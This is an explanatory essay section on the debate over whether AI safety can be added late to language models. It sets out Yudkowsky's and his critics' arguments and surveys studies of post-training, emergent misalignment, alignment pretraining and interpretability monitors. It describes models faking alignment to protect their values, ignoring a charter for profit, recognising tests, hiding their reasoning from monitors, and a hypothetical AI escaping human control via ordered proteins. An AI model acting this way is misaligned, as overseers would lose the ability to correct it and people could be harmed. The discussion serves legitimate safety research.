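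Yudkowsky had warned that the most powerful techniques might be unsuited to friendliness. Christiano took the techniques as given and looked for a safety method to suit them. In one of his proposals, a person works with several copies of a trained AI to supervise the training of a slightly more capable one, and the process repeats. In 2018 Yudkowsky objected that parts that are each nearly safe may not add up to a safe whole. He also doubted that training an AI to imitate a person would produce the desired behaviour and nothing else. Christiano's plan works only if the errors at each round stay small or get corrected, and neither man could show at the time whether they would.

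In 2023 Quintin Pope, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, challenged the idea that new abilities will make old safety methods useless. He listed eleven ambitious attempts to improve AI, including networks that edit their own weights. Most did not work very well, and he argued that the successful ones could usually be combined with existing alignment training. He expected each combination to need some adjustment, which he regarded as ordinary engineering.

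Pope also thought computer security was a poor guide to alignment. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can ruin it. More importantly, security has to withstand adversaries, who will study a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none. The training process is not an adversary of this kind, so Pope concluded that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution.

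One commenter replied that the important difference is whether a system is "thinking back". Training doesn't think back, but it searches for a program that scores well, and that program may. Pope granted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but denied that the mere possibility of one makes training a good AI adversarial. The two still disagree about how often training produces an adversary, which the comparison with security can't settle. Whether 99% is good enough also depends on what follows a failure. It would be excellent for a product that developers can recall, but a 1% chance of permanently losing control is a large risk.

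Matthew Barnett argued, also in 2023, that specifying human values had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected. They had stressed how hard it would be to write down what people care about in a form that a machine could use. But GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as sensibly as most people, and developers could consult its judgements directly. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

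Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a capable AI to understand people, and that the hard part was getting human values into the AI's preferences, not just into its model of the world. A skilled con artist, for example, understands what the victim wants. Both sides had drawn this distinction ten years earlier in Open Philanthropy's transcript, so it was not a retreat. When Yudkowsky brought up the smiley-face AI again there, Amodei and Steinhardt objected that such an AI would have a hopelessly poor understanding of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI "totally understood the difference" between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. Steinhardt himself expected that an AI would form a concept of what people want, but that nothing would connect the concept to its actions.

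Barnett still has a point about the bolt-on claim. Hibbard's proposed recogniser of happiness might have accepted a tiny smiley face, a mistake a language model would not make. Developers who want to add a description of human values to an AI now have a far better one. That description might still fail, because a powerful AI that tries to maximise a model's approval has a reason to look for cases the model judges wrongly. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2013, when he said that a learned concept of what humans approve of would include all the ways of fooling them.

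Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. On Yudkowsky's theory, the decisive evidence would be missing because it would arrive only with an AI too powerful to correct. That may be true, but it also means that the good behaviour of weaker systems can be only weak evidence against his theory.

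### Where the sides part

Much of the dispute is about the speed of takeoff. In 2013 Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually enough to plot on neat charts. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that a sufficiently capable AI would soon stop depending on human infrastructure. In his example, it emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy over several years before it can do anything like this, which would give developers time to add and improve safeguards.

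Yudkowsky and his critics also disagree about how much people can learn from failures along the way. In 2022 Christiano accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that earlier experiments can teach them nothing about how to succeed. Yudkowsky's case depends on something close to the second claim. He trusts a test of 1,000 items from a barrel to predict the next item from that barrel, but he thinks going from weaker AIs to superintelligence is like switching barrels. Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, so an AI that couldn't cope with new conditions would never reach human level. That is a good reason to expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new conditions, but it applies to values only if an AI learns them the way it learns facts, which Yudkowsky denies.

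## Can safety be added late to today's models?

The language models behind today's AI assistants offer a partial test of this dispute, because their developers do much of their safety work after a model has acquired most of its knowledge. A language model is a neural network with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During pretraining, by far the longest stage, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no fixed character. Developers often follow this with midtraining, a shorter run on more carefully chosen text.

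Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate example conversations, then to prefer the better of two answers, and often reward it for completing tasks. Training on example conversations uses far less text than training the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the base models learned from about 550 billion tokens, while training on example conversations used about 4 billion.

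Developers can work on safety before pretraining by removing or rewriting harmful text in the training data, or by adding documents about AIs that behave well. In post-training, they can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and to act on chosen values. They can also leave the finished network unchanged and add filters, which are separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns.

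### What counts as bolting on?

A filter is the nearest thing to Yudkowsky's module, since developers can attach one without changing the model's parameters. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that checking users' inputs can greatly reduce the success of attacks, though it is unlikely to stop all of them. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, however, anyone can run the model without the filter. A filter also leaves the model's aims unchanged, so Yudkowsky's objection to a separate conscience applies to it.

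Post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. It comes late, but it doesn't leave the design "otherwise completely unchanged", so the 2006 sentence doesn't rule it out. It is less clear how deep the change goes. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place. If post-training affects values the same way, it is closer to a module than it looks.

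### What late training can do

Assistants learn most of their conduct in post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter base model completed 44% of harmful prompts. After post-training that included examples of refusals, the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in standard safety tests. Leading developers use post-training to teach much more than refusal. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models and plays a crucial part in training them, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

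The effect of late safety training depends heavily on the training material. In May 2026 Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training Claude on situations close to those in a safety test lowered its rate of misconduct on the test but did not improve its results in separate audits. The company considered this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Like the tank detector in the story, Claude did better only under conditions close to its training. Broader material worked better. Documents about Claude's constitution, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical problem all improved its conduct in situations very unlike the training. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others also worked better than demonstrations alone.

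A little late training can also make a model behave worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and other models on one narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Other researchers later found that a little further training on good examples largely reversed the damage.

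The reversal is encouraging for anyone who hopes to add safety late. It suggests that a model's good and bad habits are connected, so developers do not have to correct every bad habit separately. But the same connection lets a narrow fault spread, and a small amount of training can remove a good disposition as well as restore it. If that happens, developers can repair the model again, but only while they still control it.

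Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training made models much worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict the pattern from the models' internal activity before the narrow training began, which suggests that earlier training influences which questions are most affected. But when Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining, it didn't work. They write that the best defences are still late ones, such as telling the model during the narrow training that the user asked for the bad conduct.

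### Does an earlier start help?

Later training can weaken a model's safety training, even when nobody intends it to. This is the main practical argument for starting earlier, and Maini and colleagues tested it directly. They gave several models the same post-training, including the refusals, and then trained them further on harmless material. The models differed in what they had read during pretraining:

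| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests complied with after the further training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful passages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful text | about 8% |

All the models had looked equally safe straight after post-training, so the benefit of the early work appeared only later. Maini and colleagues conclude that safety should not be "a post-hoc patch". This is close to Yudkowsky's slogan, but they are concerned with people misusing a model rather than with the model's own goals.

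The table does not separate the effect of starting early from the effect of doing more, because the rewritten text alone came to 100 billion tokens, far more than any post-training set. The warning tags allow a better comparison. When Maini and colleagues used the tags only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times the rate when they used them in pretraining. This is good evidence that timing matters for this technique, though the model was much smaller than the leading ones.

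Removing harmful text worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*, which targeted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training and did no visible harm to other abilities. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training designed to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models that relied on post-training safeguards. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot for a determined attacker.

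They also explain why their result differs from the second row of the table. A model cannot easily work out precise scientific facts it has never read. Harmful tendencies don't require precise knowledge, and a model may need to have seen examples of bad conduct to recognise and refuse it. Friendliness is a matter of tendencies, so the strongest evidence for early intervention concerns a different problem from Yudkowsky's.

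*Alignment Pretraining* is closer to Yudkowsky's subject. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. The tests described situations involving, for example, deception, shutdown or the pursuit of power, and offered a good and a bad action. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. A dose of about 1% added documents in which AIs choose the good action brought this down to 9%. After both models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

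Tice's group wrote the documents around the test questions, which might have made the result look better than it was. But the rate among base models also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions for which the group had written no documents. Post-training was at a disadvantage because its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic text and dangerous requests, while the tests dealt with an AI's own misconduct. The experiment therefore doesn't show that early documents beat post-training aimed at the same faults. It also didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

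The documents also worked when added late. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base training, the finished assistants chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents ran throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much added text, and developers could apply it to an existing base model. Giving the model a broad picture of good conduct before post-training seems to have mattered more than giving it that picture from the start of training.

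Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more closely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They used Maini's materials and a model of the same size, and introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. In ordinary use, starting after 20% was among the safest choices at every stage they tested. Starting at the beginning was best only when they also used the warning tags to steer the model's output. The finding counts against a general rule that earlier is better, but it does not support ignoring safety at first, because the delayed models had read only safe text before the interventions began.

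Tice and colleagues suggest another reason to start early. A model that recognises it is in training may pretend to have the values its developers want, to protect the ones it has. If it began post-training with good values, it might be less likely to pick up a bad goal and then protect it. This idea is the closest the recent work comes to Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that resists correction, but Tice and colleagues left it for others to test.

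### When early and late training conflict

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training works against alignment midtraining. The models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, had to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Midtraining used 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules. The models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the two choices later differed, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

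Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still knew the rules, and it said it preferred them to profit about as often as before. In a related experiment, models quoted the charter in their written reasoning and then chose profit. These results are a small example of the gap between understanding values and acting on them, which Barnett and Yudkowsky argued about in 2023.

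The late examples could correct a motive as well as corrupt one, and in both cases they had more influence than midtraining. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when 2% of the late examples favoured the charter. Midtraining helped most with rules that the late examples did not cover. When they covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them in midtraining, and 19% if it had not.

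The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment only once. They also expect leading developers to have better methods. The companies' published results are mixed. Baines and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found the benefits of such documents can last through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found the benefits tend to disappear when a model learns to reason. On this evidence, early training is useful alongside good post-training but does not work well in place of it.

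### Can developers see what the training did?

Developers would like to look inside a model because it can endorse a charter and then ignore it. The transparency that Yudkowsky thought might make Friendly AI easier is still a long way off. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, used to aim for a complete account of their mechanisms. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and co-authors reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

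Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. One such tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

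Researchers apply these tools to networks that already exist, so some transparency can come late too. It falls well short of the understanding Yudkowsky wanted, but a monitor can detect a model's unstated plans without a full account of how the model works. Such monitors are also becoming more necessary, because reading what a model writes is becoming a weaker check on what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

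### Why the risk has been low so far

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the models covered were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected all their behaviour and went unnoticed. The company based this partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its tests of the current ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

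Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. If the reviewers are right, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of how well late safety training works, because a badly aligned model too weak to cause one would have the same record. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

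The training experiments also leave open whether safety can be added late to a system far more capable than its overseers. The models in these experiments were far less capable than the researchers, who knew the right answer to every test question and could retrain any model that failed. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system that might deceive its overseers or prevent them from retraining it.

The experiments also involved only a few rounds of further training, all chosen by people. A self-improving AI would choose the changes itself and might make a very large number of them. Models are getting closer to doing this work. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for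 automated AI research. One test question in *Alignment Pretraining* asks a model that is designing its successor whether to give the successor its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can pick the right answer, but it can't build the successor, so the test can't show whether the goal would survive.
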